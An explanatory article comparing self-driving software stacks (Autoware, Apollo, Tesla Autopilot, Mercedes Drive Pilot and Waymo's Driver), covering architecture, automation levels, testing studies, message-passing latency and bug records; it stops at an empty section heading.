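# Comparing self-driving stacks: what can be learned from Autoware, Tesla Autopilot, Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot and Waymo's Driver

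## What a driving stack is, and why these four are hard to compare

A driving stack is the software, with its sensors and computers, that senses a vehicle's surroundings and steers, brakes and accelerates in response. Some stacks drive only while a person watches the road, and others drive cars with nobody in them. Four of the best known are Autoware, Tesla Autopilot, Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot and Waymo's Driver. These are different kinds of thing, though people who ask which is safest or most advanced tend to assume they are the same.

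These four are hard to compare because they are different kinds of product. Autoware is software that the Japanese company TIER IV originally developed and a foundation now maintains, and users have to supply their own vehicle. Autopilot is a driver-assistance product in cars that Tesla sells to the public. Tesla also sells a more ambitious product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, as Lambert reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026). Drive Pilot is a feature that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. Mercedes has left it out of the new S-Class and the revised EQS, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). Waymo's Driver is part of a taxi service that has its own vehicles and remote staff who help them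 when they get stuck.

### One pedestrian, seven modules

Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h on a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* documents a rule-based stack in which seven modules together produce the car's response: sensing, map, localisation, perception, planning, control and the vehicle interface.

The raw data come from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and motion sensors. Sensing software cleans up the data, but at this point the pedestrian is only a cluster of laser returns and a patch of pixels. Localisation meanwhile works out where the car is on an HD map, a detailed stored map of lanes, signals and road shape. The map helps to determine whether a person two metres ahead and one to the left is on the pavement or in the lane.

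Perception turns the cluster into an object with a position and a label. Tracking the object over successive readings gives it a speed and a direction, and from these a prediction step estimates where the person will be over the next few seconds. (Autoware puts prediction inside perception. Other designs give it a module of its own.)

Planning already has a route to the destination, but it must now replace the current trajectory with one that stops short of the pedestrian. A trajectory is a list of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed, and here the speeds fall to zero. Control then converts the trajectory into a steering angle and an acceleration. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) gives the default maximum interval between commands as 0.03 seconds. At 50 km/h the car travels about 40 centimetres in that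 time. One available steering method, pure pursuit, picks a waypoint ahead, finds the curvature *k* of the arc that leads to it, and turns the front wheels to the angle arctan(*Lk*), where *L* is the distance between the axles. A separate routine controls speed, and in this case it commands hard braking. The vehicle interface passes the command to the brakes and returns the car's new state to the other modules, and the loop runs again.

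Mistakes pass down this chain. If perception misses the pedestrian, planning will produce a trajectory straight down the lane, control will follow it accurately, and the car will hit the pedestrian.

An end-to-end model replaces most of the chain with one neural network, trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a trajectory or driving commands. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes a plan to move to such a model in stages. First, a learned planner replaces the hand-written planning rules while perception stays the same. Next, perception is also learned, but it still passes its results to planning in a form that people can inspect. Later, a single network produces the trajectory without separately detecting traffic lights, lanes or pedestrians, and an ordinary control module follows that trajectory. The document also describes a hybrid in which separate lidar and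 radar modules check the network's output for obstacles it has missed. For now, Autoware uses the rule-based stack by default, but users can choose a learned planner at launch, according to its *Architecture design*.

Learning is attractive for situations that are hard to write rules for, such as merging or giving way, because human driving supplies plenty of examples. But a single network is hard to debug and validate, as Autoware's developers acknowledge, because it leaves no record of intermediate steps, only values inside the network. With a modular stack, an engineer can check the logs after a near miss to see whether perception found the pedestrian, whether their predicted path stayed on the pavement, or whether planning braked too late. A network that simply imitates people may also learn their bad habits, such as driving through stop signs.

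### Two meanings of "controller"

In the narrow sense, a controller is the control module, which makes the vehicle follow a trajectory already planned. Ishii uses the word this way, and so does *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025), which compares Autoware with Apollo, another open-source stack. People who write about software testing often use it to mean the whole system that drives the car. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls Interfuser an "end-to-end AV controller", although Interfuser starts from raw sensor data rather than a planned trajectory.

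The statement "the controller does not detect pedestrians" is true of Autoware's control module, which receives a finished trajectory, but false of Interfuser, which has to detect them itself because no other component does.

The ambiguity of "controller" can make a result seem broader than it is. Ishii proved safety properties for a simplified mathematical model of Autoware's trajectory follower, then monitored the real software in two simulators to check how far its behaviour stayed within the model. The simulated car had to drive from a standstill to a goal on a map of Shinjuku, in Tokyo, and stop there. It came within about 0.2–0.4 metres of its target positions and 0.8 metres per second of its target speeds. This is useful evidence about trajectory following, but a reader who takes "controller" in the broad sense could think that Ishii had verified Autoware's driving. A car that ran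 over a pedestrian might have stayed within the same bounds.

### Who has to brake

How much of the driving a stack does is separate from how its modules fit together. The usual terms for the amount of automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that sorts driving automation into levels by what the human must do.

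At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed, but its ability to recognise and respond to events is limited, so a driver must watch the road throughout and step in when necessary. These systems are usually called driver assistance, although the standard uses that name for Level 1, where the system either steers or controls speed but not both at once. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all of the driving within set conditions. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must take over on request, and the system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. It must also handle events that leave too little time for a handover, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between two vans. At Level 4, high automation, nobody needs to take over. If the system fails or reaches the limits of its set conditions, it must bring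 the car to a safe stop on its own.

| Stack | Level | Who must respond to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as sold to owners | 2 | The driver, if the system does not |
| Drive Pilot | 3 | The system, while engaged |
| Waymo's Driver | 4 | The system |
| Autoware | Depends on the installation; researchers often treat it as Level 4 | The system at Level 4, with a safety driver as backup in many test cars |

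The level of automation determines whose performance a crash rate measures. When a Tesla on Autopilot crashes, both the software and the driver have failed to prevent it, and when it avoids a crash, either may deserve the credit. Autopilot's crash rate therefore measures the software and its supervising drivers together, while Waymo's driverless cars have no supervising driver. A tester who lets Full Self-Driving continue without touching the controls is measuring the software alone, which is informative but isn't how Tesla tells owners to use the system.

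SAE International says that the manufacturer assigns the level, as a statement of design intent, and that no set of tests could establish it conclusively. A Level 4 prototype stays Level 4 even with a test driver at the wheel. This makes sense as a definition, but it makes crash counts hard to interpret, because the test driver may have prevented crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, avoided this problem by computing Waymo's crash rate only from miles with no human driver in the vehicle.

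Remote staff complicate the comparison a little further. SAE International separates remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person advises the car while the system goes on driving, for example by telling it that the object in the lane is an empty bag. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes, which doesn't count as automation. US crash reports have a field for remote operators, but Teoh and colleagues point out that it doesn't distinguish between the two. In their data, every crash report that listed a remote person came from Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed its service, and the field was marked "none" for Waymo's driverless crashes.

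A manufacturer's name doesn't determine the level of automation either. One car can have features at several levels. The system Mercedes is now bringing to American buyers is Level 2, as Bierenkoven explained after a demonstration in San Francisco in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*.

### Where the stack is supposed to work

A level means little without the system's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and places it is designed for. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but SAE International notes that a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is harder to build. SAE therefore treats the level numbers as labels rather than a ranking by merit. An ODD may reflect business choices as well as technical limits, so a narrow one doesn't prove that a stack is weak.

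The operating conditions of the four overlap less than one might expect. According to 凤凰网, Drive Pilot worked only on congested motorways, up to 64 km/h, in daylight and good weather, where an HD map was available. Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways between July 2021 and December 2024. So during that period the two systems, which both drove without supervision, never did so on the same kind of road. Any difference between their crash records would partly reflect the difference between traffic jams and city streets, and there is no obvious way to correct for this.

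### What outsiders can get at

Autoware's code is open to anyone. Ishii instrumented the control module to record its internal signals, and users can replace whole modules with their own. Autoware installations can therefore differ from one another. Ishii used pure pursuit steering, for example, but the software also offers model predictive control. An experiment is evidence about the exact version and configuration tested, and its results may not apply to another Autoware installation.

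A tester can buy a Tesla, put obstacles in front of it and record what it does, but won't learn much about why. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of Autoware and a Tesla at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The researchers ran Autoware in a simulated copy of the track and then on a Lincoln MKZ equipped for the purpose. They tested Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 in the Tesla Model 3 it came in. The Autoware result therefore depends partly on the Lincoln's brakes and sensors, and other researchers might have chosen a different car. The Tesla result applies to a product that people use, but only to that version. Testers could once get Drive Pilot in the same way, but they now have to find an older Mercedes that still has it.

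Waymo's Driver is not for sale, so researchers can hail a ride but can't take the car to a test track or stage a pedestrian in front of it. They have to rely on crash reports, official filings and what Waymo publishes. Teoh and colleagues took their crash data from reports filed under the Standing General Order, a US order that requires companies to report certain crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles. They got the mileage from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report it.

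Public records can be incomplete even for a car that anyone can buy. In October 2026, Lambert reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) that a Tesla had crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man. Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but the public version has redactions, and owning an identical Tesla would not reveal what was removed.

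### What a comparison can be about

Comparing Autoware and Apollo can mean quite different kinds of work. One kind compares their designs. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* does this, comparing the two stacks' components and measuring the middleware that carries messages between them. This work requires access to the code, and it can explain a difference in behaviour that has already been observed, but it can't show which stack would have stopped for a pedestrian.

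To find that out, someone has to put the stacks in the same situation and watch. The Mcity tests do this for operating conditions the researchers chose: city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime, with sun or cloud. A set scenario allows a fair comparison and can include dangers that are rare in ordinary traffic. It doesn't measure how often those dangers occur on real roads, and a good score in a staged emergency doesn't translate directly into fewer crashes per mile.

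Crash rates measure results on the road. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes of the kind people would report to the police and found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They did not compare Waymo with another stack, and they apply the result only to the driverless vehicles they studied.

Much of the research literature compares test methods and uses a stack only to try them out. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) used one language model to write traffic scenarios meant to cause collisions in CARLA, a driving simulator, and a second to give advice whenever the search stalled. The goal was to find collisions that a better stack could have avoided, since those are the ones that help a developer. A collision counted as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the tested car had five metres of room to the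 side or enough clear road ahead to stop. By this measure, 39.8% of collisions were avoidable with CARLA's built-in autopilot driving, and 84.1% with a learned stack based on TransFuser.

Even the car's speed made a large difference. When Ghazal and colleagues slowed the same autopilot by a fifth, the avoidable share rose from 39.8% to 80.3%. Their method stayed ahead of its two rivals at both speeds, but PAFOT led ChatScene 30.9% to 23.6% at the higher speed and trailed it 30.8% to 78.7% at the lower one. A developer who chose between those two using only the first experiment would have picked the worse one for the slower car. Ghazal and colleagues limit their claims to the two stacks they ran, and note that they did not test Apollo or Autoware.

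Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that this dependence is general. They say that how well a test method works depends on how the stack chooses between manoeuvres, and on whether it does the same thing when the same situation recurs. They tested eight open stacks and found that most did not choose rationally and consistently in this sense. If a stack brakes for the pedestrian on one run but not on the next, a single pass is weak evidence about how that stack will behave, and even weaker evidence about a different one.

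## Autoware and Apollo: two stacks whose code is open

Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, is the other large driving stack with public code. Comparing it with Autoware is a good way to find out how much access to code helps.

### Who makes Autoware and where it drives

Shinpei Kato was an associate professor at Nagoya University when he released Autoware in 2015 as a platform for researchers. He now runs TIER IV, which was founded that December and has led Autoware's development throughout, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自動運転ソフト「Autoware 2.0」公開 AI方式に対応、ティアフォーが開発主導* (2026). TIER IV later transferred all its rights to Autoware to the Autoware Foundation, an industry body with 80 members, including the chip designer Arm and Amazon's cloud business. The code is on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can download and change it for free. TIER IV offers products and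 services based on it, on the grounds that running the software takes a lot of expertise.

Much of the recent news about Autoware's use on vehicles is about buses. In Munich, TIER IV is working with the city's technical university on a full-size city bus (TIER IV, 2026). 日本時事新聞's *ティアフォー、豪州に自動運転バス 15人乗りの電気バスで試験、公道での実証目指す* (2026) reports that a 15-seat electric bus has finished its runs on a test track in Australia, and that the transport research body NTRO plans to offer trials that include public roads. BriefGlance's *Tier IV Releases Level 4 Autonomy Software, Expanding Open-Source Ecosystem* lists test cars: a Toyota in Tokyo, a Hyundai in Pittsburgh and a Volkswagen in Munich.

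The largest project is TIER IV's plan to gradually introduce a partly learned version of the stack at 50 locations in Japan from early 2026, which James (2025) reported in *Tier IV unveils end-to-end architecture for Level 4+ autonomy available via Autoware*. The plan isn't evidence of how well the software drives. When TIER IV announced its part in Autoware 2.0 in November 2026, it named no carmaker that would use the new version and gave no date for a commercial product.

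### Inside the rule-based stack

The rule-based stack is still the default in version 2.0.0. It has the same seven components that handled the pedestrian between the vans, but most of them contain several parts that a tester can change separately.

*Sensing* consists of the sensor drivers and the software that cleans up the sensor data. *Map* supplies a point cloud map, which is a three-dimensional record of surfaces along the road, and a vector map of lanes, boundaries and signals.

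*Localisation* matches the current lidar scan against the point-cloud map using the normal distributions transform. This method divides the map into cells and stores the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of the points in each one. It starts with a guess at the car's position and heading, places the scan on the map accordingly, and scores each scanned point *x* by exp(−½(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)), which is close to 1 when the point lies where the map has a surface. It then adjusts the guess until the total score stops improving. A Kalman filter combines the result with data from motion sensors and satellite positioning, giving more weight to whichever estimate is less uncertain at the time.

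*Perception* has three branches. The first detects, tracks and predicts moving objects, the second marks out obstacles, and the third finds traffic lights and classifies their colour. Many of these modules, including the lidar object detectors, are already neural networks, as Autoware's developers point out, so "rule-based" mainly describes the planning.

*Planning* finds a route, and then a scenario selector chooses between lane driving and parking. Lane driving has its own modules for tasks such as changing lanes and handling intersections and traffic signals. A velocity smoother adjusts the speeds along the resulting trajectory, and a validator checks the trajectory before it reaches *control*. Finally, the *vehicle interface* translates commands into the message format of a particular vehicle, so a bus and a Lincoln need different interfaces even if everything upstream is the same.

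The foundation maintains the stable packages as Autoware Core. Extra features and experimental methods go into a second layer, Autoware Universe.

### Generators and a selector

This pipeline is awkward for newer kinds of planner. An end-to-end model that goes straight from camera images to a trajectory doesn't need a separate perception module, and it has no obvious place in the pipeline. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* describes a design that avoids this problem by treating everything before the finished trajectory as a black box, called a generator. A generator can be the whole rule-based planning stack, a single neural network, or a company's secret in-house model. Several generators can run in parallel, each proposing one or more candidate trajectories.

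A selector then decides which candidate the car will follow. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* sets out four steps:

1. Merge the latest candidates from all the generators.
2. Pass them through a safety gate, which removes any that fail a check. The built-in checks cover the vehicle's physical limits, map boundaries it must not cross, traffic lights and crosswalks.
3. Rank the remaining candidates by safety risk, by which generator they came from and, optionally, by measures of quality.
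4. Convert the best one into the format that the control module expects.

Suppose a learned planner has picked up the human habit of creeping through red lights and outputs a trajectory that does so. The safety gate checks the trajectory against the map and the state of the signal, and rejects it. The car instead follows a trajectory that a simple backup planner has meanwhile produced, and stops at the line.

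The gate is useful because it can reject a bad trajectory without anyone having to understand the neural network. But it relies on the same map and perception as other parts of the stack. If perception misclassifies the red light as green, the gate will let the car through. The built-in checks also lack a general check for collisions away from crosswalks, so the gate might not reject a trajectory that hits the pedestrian between the vans. Developers can add their own checks, and the risk score in the ranking might catch such a case.

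### What version 2.0.0 runs

Most of this design is not yet in use. Version 2.0.0, dated 29 October 2026 on GitHub, contains the selector's code but does not launch it. The user picks one planner at startup, and only that one runs.

| Part | Job | Status in 2.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based scenario planner | Makes the trajectory | Runs by default |
| Diffusion Planner | Makes the trajectory with a neural network | Runs instead, if the user chooses it |
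| Trajectory modifier | Adjusts the Diffusion Planner's candidates and passes on the first | Runs with the Diffusion Planner |
| Planning validator | Checks the trajectory before control receives it | Runs with either planner |
| Minimum rule-based planner | Follows the lane centre as a backup | In the repository, not launched |
| Trajectory selector, with safety gate and ranking | Rejects unsafe candidates and picks the best | In the repository, not launched |

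This setup doesn't compare trajectories. The first candidate is usually the only one, because the Diffusion Planner makes just one by default. If the planner produced a trajectory that ran a red light, the planning validator would be the only check before the control module, since the backup planner isn't running either.

Someone who installs version 2.0.0, switches on the Diffusion Planner and records a hundred safe trips has learned nothing about the safety gate. The launch publicity could give a different impression. The foundation announced that several generators can run in the same system, as 日本時事新聞 reported, and the design does allow this.

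### The Diffusion Planner

The Diffusion Planner replaces only the planning rules. It reads the car's position and recent motion, the vector map, the route, the traffic lights and the objects that perception has tracked. So, like the rule-based planner, it can't avoid a pedestrian whom perception has missed.

It works by removing noise. In training, the developers mix a real trajectory *x*₀ with random noise *ε* to get *x*ₜ = *α*(*t*)*x*₀ + *σ*(*t*)*ε*. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, *α* shrinks and *σ* grows, until almost nothing but noise remains. The network learns to estimate the clean trajectory from the noisy one and the scene. On the road, it runs the process backwards, starting from noise near *t* = 1. It estimates a clean trajectory, moves part of the way towards it and repeats, usually for ten steps. It generates eight-second trajectories for 33 road users, including the car, so it plans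 the car's path and predicts everybody else's at the same time.

Li, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning*, split this planner into separate parts. In the original version, the part of the network that encodes the scene ran again at every step, although the scene had not changed. They ran it once and stored the result. On a desktop processor, this cut the time per plan from 328 to 53 milliseconds, where the limit was 100. The 328 figure doesn't show that the released version was too slow to use, because they calculated it from the timings of the separate parts and the original planner runs on a graphics card.

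They also tried fewer steps. With three steps, the trajectory ended 0.36 metres from the ten-step version's endpoint using a better numerical method, and 0.61 metres from it using the simpler method. These distances measure agreement with the planner's own slower output, which may or may not be good driving.

Finally, Li, Thompson and colleagues put their version of the planner into the full Autoware stack and drove a city route in AWSIM, a simulator made for Autoware. The car completed the route without a collision over slightly more than 600 planning cycles, or about a minute of driving at ten cycles a second. This shows that the planner works with the rest of the stack in real time, but they acknowledge that one minute in one scenario leaves most situations untested.

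Open code is also less useful with the Diffusion Planner than with the rule-based planner. If the rule-based planner stops for no apparent reason, an engineer can find the condition in the code that made it stop. The Diffusion Planner's code and weights are public, but TIER IV trained it on internal data and has not published exactly what was in each version's training set. According to Autoware Foundation's *Diffusion Planner for Autoware* (2026), the planner's performance on other vehicles and in other operating conditions is "not publicly characterized".

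### "Tested on Autoware"

The command that starts Autoware's planning simulator takes the map, vehicle model, sensor model and planner setting as separate arguments. Changing any of them changes the stack being tested, so "we tested our method on Autoware" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

The version matters because the defaults and available parts change. For the learned planner, the model version also matters. The foundation released three model versions in the first three months of 2026. The second had the same weights as the first, so it should drive the same way. The third took in up to 60 lines from the map, compared with 10 for the earlier two. Version 2.0.0 uses a fourth version of the model.

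The planner setting determines whether hand-written rules or a neural network chose the trajectory. The stack takes lane shapes and signal positions from the map, so a missing stop line could look like a planning failure. With a different sensor set, the same perception code may detect a pedestrian earlier or later. A study of steering would also need to specify the control method.

Even then, the name "Autoware" covers more than the release. The Universe layer contains VAD, a single network that turns six camera images into trajectories and was trained on simulated driving in CARLA, but the default launch files don't start it. Vision Pilot, a separate project, is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. On 11 November 2026, less than two weeks after 2.0.0, the foundation released AutoE2E, an end-to-end model intended for anything from advanced driver assistance to Level 4, according to Autoware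 Foundation's *News*. TIER IV (2026) announced its own open-source end-to-end driving software the same day. Four research groups could each test a different one of these systems, report results "on Autoware", and share almost no driving code.

The foundation seems to have recognised the problem. Version 2.0 came with Autoware Reference Design, a scheme that documents a vehicle, its operating conditions and a recommended software configuration together so that others can reproduce the setup. Each design is supposed to separate its makers' goals from what they have demonstrated. If researchers adopt the scheme, they could cite a published design instead of giving a long list of settings.

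### Apollo, module by module

Hee-Yang Jung, Dong-Hee Paek and Seung-Hyun Kong compared Autoware with Apollo in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms*. They read the source code and documentation of both in January 2025. They cite the version 10.0 documentation for Apollo and the main development branch for Autoware. That branch changes constantly, and they don't say which commit they read. Their description of Autoware is therefore about 21 months older than 2.0.0 and doesn't cover Diffusion Planner.

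The two stacks have the same overall shape but use different methods at each stage.

| Module | Autoware | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Satellite signals alone | Adds corrections from ground reference stations |
| Lidar positioning | Normal distributions transform | Flattens the scan to a view from above, then matches it to the map |
| Radar perception | Hand-built models | Hand-built models or neural networks |
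| Choice of scenario | Plans for lane driving and parking in parallel, then picks one | Picks one scenario, then plans only for that |
| Steering | Pure pursuit or model predictive control | Linear quadratic regulator |
| Speed | PID control | PID control |
| Combined steering and speed | None | Model predictive control |

Ground corrections should make Apollo's satellite positioning more accurate, which would matter most where the lidar has few surfaces to match. Jung and colleagues expect Apollo's planner to save computation by not planning for scenarios it won't use, but they did not time either planner.

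The steering methods differ in how far they look ahead and what they can take into account. Pure pursuit uses simple geometry, while a linear quadratic regulator uses a simplified model of how the car responds to steering. If *e* is the vector of tracking errors, such as distance from the path and error in heading, and *u* is the steering command, the regulator minimises the sum over time of *e*ᵀ*Qe* + *u*ᵀ*Ru*. The designer chooses the matrices *Q* and *R* to set how heavily errors are penalised relative to sharp steering. The solution is *u* = −*Ke*, so the car only has to multiply its current errors by a set of gains *K*.

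Model predictive control solves a similar problem at every cycle, over a short stretch of road ahead, and applies only the first command. Unlike the basic regulator, it can respect hard limits, such as the wheels' maximum steering angle, but it takes more computing. Apollo's combined version also handles steering and speed together, which should help when they affect each other strongly, as in a fast bend. Both stacks offer model predictive control in some form, so a comparison of their steering needs to specify which controller each was using.

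Jung and colleagues also counted the components in each module. Autoware had more lidar components than Apollo (17 to 9) but fewer camera components (2 to 13). It also had more traffic-rule components (14 to 9) but fewer scenarios (7 to 12). Each had three control methods.

A developer can use these counts to see which components each stack offers. A researcher whose car has many cameras, for example, might reasonably start with Apollo. The counts don't measure which stack drives better. Many of the components are alternatives, so a car with 17 lidar components doesn't use all of them to detect a pedestrian. Programmers also divide their code differently, so one team's single component may do the job of another team's three. Apollo's planner has a further category, "task", with 21 entries, and Autoware's has no equivalent.

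### How fast the messages travel

Jung and colleagues took measurements from running software only for the middleware, which carries data between modules. Autoware uses the robotics framework ROS 2, which in this experiment passed messages through a program called Fast DDS. Fast DDS converts a large message into packets, sends them and reassembles them at the other end. Apollo's CyberRT instead writes the data to memory that both modules can access, and the receiving module reads it there.

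They ran both on one desktop computer with an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 5800X processor and 64 GB of memory. They set Fast DDS to use TCP, a protocol that resends lost packets. They used four kinds of load, two imitating ordinary and high-frequency modules and two imitating ordinary and high-end sensors.

| Load | Fast DDS delay (µs) | CyberRT delay (µs) | Fast DDS memory (MB) | CyberRT memory (MB) |
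|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary module | 153 | 0.11 | 259 | 265 |
| High-frequency module | 139 | 0.05 | 260 | 262 |
| Ordinary sensor | 11,126 | 0.27 | 270 | 298 |
| High-end sensor | 38,075 | 1.72 | 395 | 499 |

For high-end sensor data, CyberRT was about 22,000 times faster and used about 100 MB more memory, which seems small on a machine with 64 GB. Neither system lost any messages, but with CyberRT, data can become corrupted if one module writes to the shared memory while another is reading it, so programmers have to coordinate access carefully.

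The ratio makes the difference sound larger than it would be on the road. In 38,075 microseconds, or about 38 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 53 centimetres. That could matter to the pedestrian, particularly if the data has to make several such trips. But if Autoware's perception recognised the pedestrian a tenth of a second sooner than Apollo's, that would more than make up for one slow delivery. The experiment didn't include perception, a planner or a car, so it can't show which of the two would stop first.

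The result also comes from a single configuration. A different setting for Fast DDS might have narrowed the gap, and Autoware has changed since. The documentation for Autoware 2.0.0 lists a package, agnocast, that lets modules exchange data without copying it, much as CyberRT does. Anyone choosing between the stacks based on message delays would have to repeat the measurement with the current versions.

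### What the bug reports contain

Projects with public code usually also have a public record of their bugs. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined the records of both projects up to mid-2019, a total of 16,851 commits. They searched the titles and tags of accepted code changes for words such as "fix", "error" and "fault", and found 336 candidates in Apollo and 430 in Autoware. Two researchers reviewed each candidate separately and then settled their disagreements. The final count was 243 bugs in Apollo and 256 in Autoware, with some bugs counted more than once because they fitted several categories.

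The two most common causes were faulty algorithms, with 139 bugs, and faulty configuration, with 136. Autoware had 102 of the configuration bugs. Many of these stopped the software from compiling, often because a new version of ROS had broken something, so they inconvenienced developers but could not affect a car on the road.

Planning had 135 bugs, more than any other component, and 93 of them were in Apollo's planner. The control module, the "controller" in the narrow sense, had only four across both projects. A test method that examined only trajectory following would therefore probably have missed most of these bugs. Garcia and colleagues argue that researchers had concentrated too much on object detection and should pay more attention to planning.

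Garcia and colleagues also counted 140 bugs that directly affected driving, for example by making the car turn at the wrong angle or follow the wrong speed. Adding up their categories gives 100 for Apollo and 40 for Autoware. The study covers only bugs that people found, reported and fixed, so the difference doesn't show that Apollo is more dangerous. Apollo's developers may simply have put more effort into finding driving bugs, as the researchers point out. There are also no mileage figures, so the counts can't be turned into a rate per mile.

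The records do contain an explanation for each mistake. One bug in Apollo's planner was in the condition that checks whether the car is below its speed limit for a U-turn. A tester without access to the code might have noticed the car taking some U-turns badly, but could only have guessed whether perception, planning or control was responsible. Garcia and colleagues could read the condition, the developers' discussion and the correction. They could also measure how hard the mistakes were to repair. Fixing a faulty algorithm took 104 lines of code on average, which is a lot for automatic repair tools to handle.

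Software crashes made up 53 of the bugs, but the reports rarely described what the car would have done when the software failed, such as rolling to a halt or continuing to accelerate. Only five reports explicitly described a safety or security problem, though many of the driving bugs were probably dangerous but not labelled as such.

The study is now mostly of historical interest, at least for Autoware. The version it covers, Autoware.AI, ran on the first generation of ROS, according to the Autoware Foundation. Its redesigned successor for ROS 2 was first released on 15 July 2019 (*Autoware.Auto release announcement*), the same day the researchers stopped collecting data. The general pattern may have persisted, however. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware and again found that path planning and configuration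 were among the things developers most often had to fix.

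## Waymo's Driver: a closed system with many published papers

Waymo keeps its code private, so nobody outside the company can study its bugs the way Garcia and colleagues studied Apollo's. But it publishes engineering posts and research papers, and US rules require it to file a report when it recalls its software. Some of these documents describe the system in its taxis, and others describe research models that Waymo has not deployed. Outsiders have also filled some of the gaps with guesses. A reader therefore needs to know whether a claim comes from Waymo and, if so, whether it is about the deployed system or a research model.

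### Sensors and maps

The current, sixth-generation hardware has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and external microphones, and its range is up to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024). The fifth generation, on Jaguar I-PACE cars, had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Electrek. Waymo (2026) says that covering the car's surroundings takes fewer of its new 17-megapixel cameras than it would 5- or 8-megapixel ones. Short-range lidars cover the same areas as the cameras and measure distances accurately, which should help when a pedestrian steps out close to the car. The microphones pick up sirens, often before the emergency vehicle is in view.

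Both generations are in use. A November 2026 recall covered 4,488 vehicles across the two (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A result from a Jaguar with 29 cameras may not hold for the newer vehicles, the Ojai and the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

The deployed system also uses HD maps. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input, a kind of memory that helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads. The map also frees the onboard computer to process whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. Waymo doesn't explain how the software weighs the map against the sensors when they disagree.

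A recall can also cover maps. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, covers software from before one date and maps from before another. So identifying a version of Waymo's stack would require the map version as well as the software release, much as with Autoware.

### From sensors to a trajectory

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the driving software in detail, including a large neural network called the Waymo Foundation Model. One part of this network, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, such as a pedestrian between two vans. Another part is a vision-language model, which works with both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then on driving data to interpret unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle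 ahead is on fire, this model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if the lane past the fire is physically clear. A third part, the world decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory.

Waymo acknowledges that vision-language models are too slow to control a car in real time, so the one in its Driver only provides hints. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the faster part of the system has to brake.

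Whether this counts as an end-to-end model depends on how strictly one uses the term. In training, error signals can pass back through the whole network, from the trajectory to the sensor processing, so the parts learn together. They exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers that people can't easily interpret, but the network also outputs objects and road layouts in a form that other software can check. Waymo objects to *pure* end-to-end systems, which turn pixels directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial reason to criticise pure end-to-end systems, since it has competitors that rely on them, but Autoware's developers have similar concerns.

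The full-size model doesn't run in the taxis. Waymo adapts it into large "teacher" models, which are too big for a vehicle's computer, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do. The student that drives has a similar structure to its teacher. Waymo says this process keeps the large models' performance, but gives no figures. The account of the Foundation Model is therefore a reasonable guide to how the onboard software is structured, but a weaker guide to how well it drives.

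Much of the training happens in simulation, where the Driver receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Another model, the Critic, helps by rating the quality of its driving. The Critic also flags poor driving in records of real trips. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments, trains the Driver on them and tests the result in simulation. Waymo then reviews the new version's safety before releasing it.

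The Driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same Foundation Model. Waymo presents this as an advantage because an improvement to the shared model can help all three. But the three could also share weaknesses. If the Foundation Model represents a rare situation poorly, the Driver may handle it badly and the Critic may not detect the mistake. Waymo says that without a good Critic the Driver would risk "grading its own homework", but outsiders can't tell how independent the Critic is.

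### The check on the trajectory

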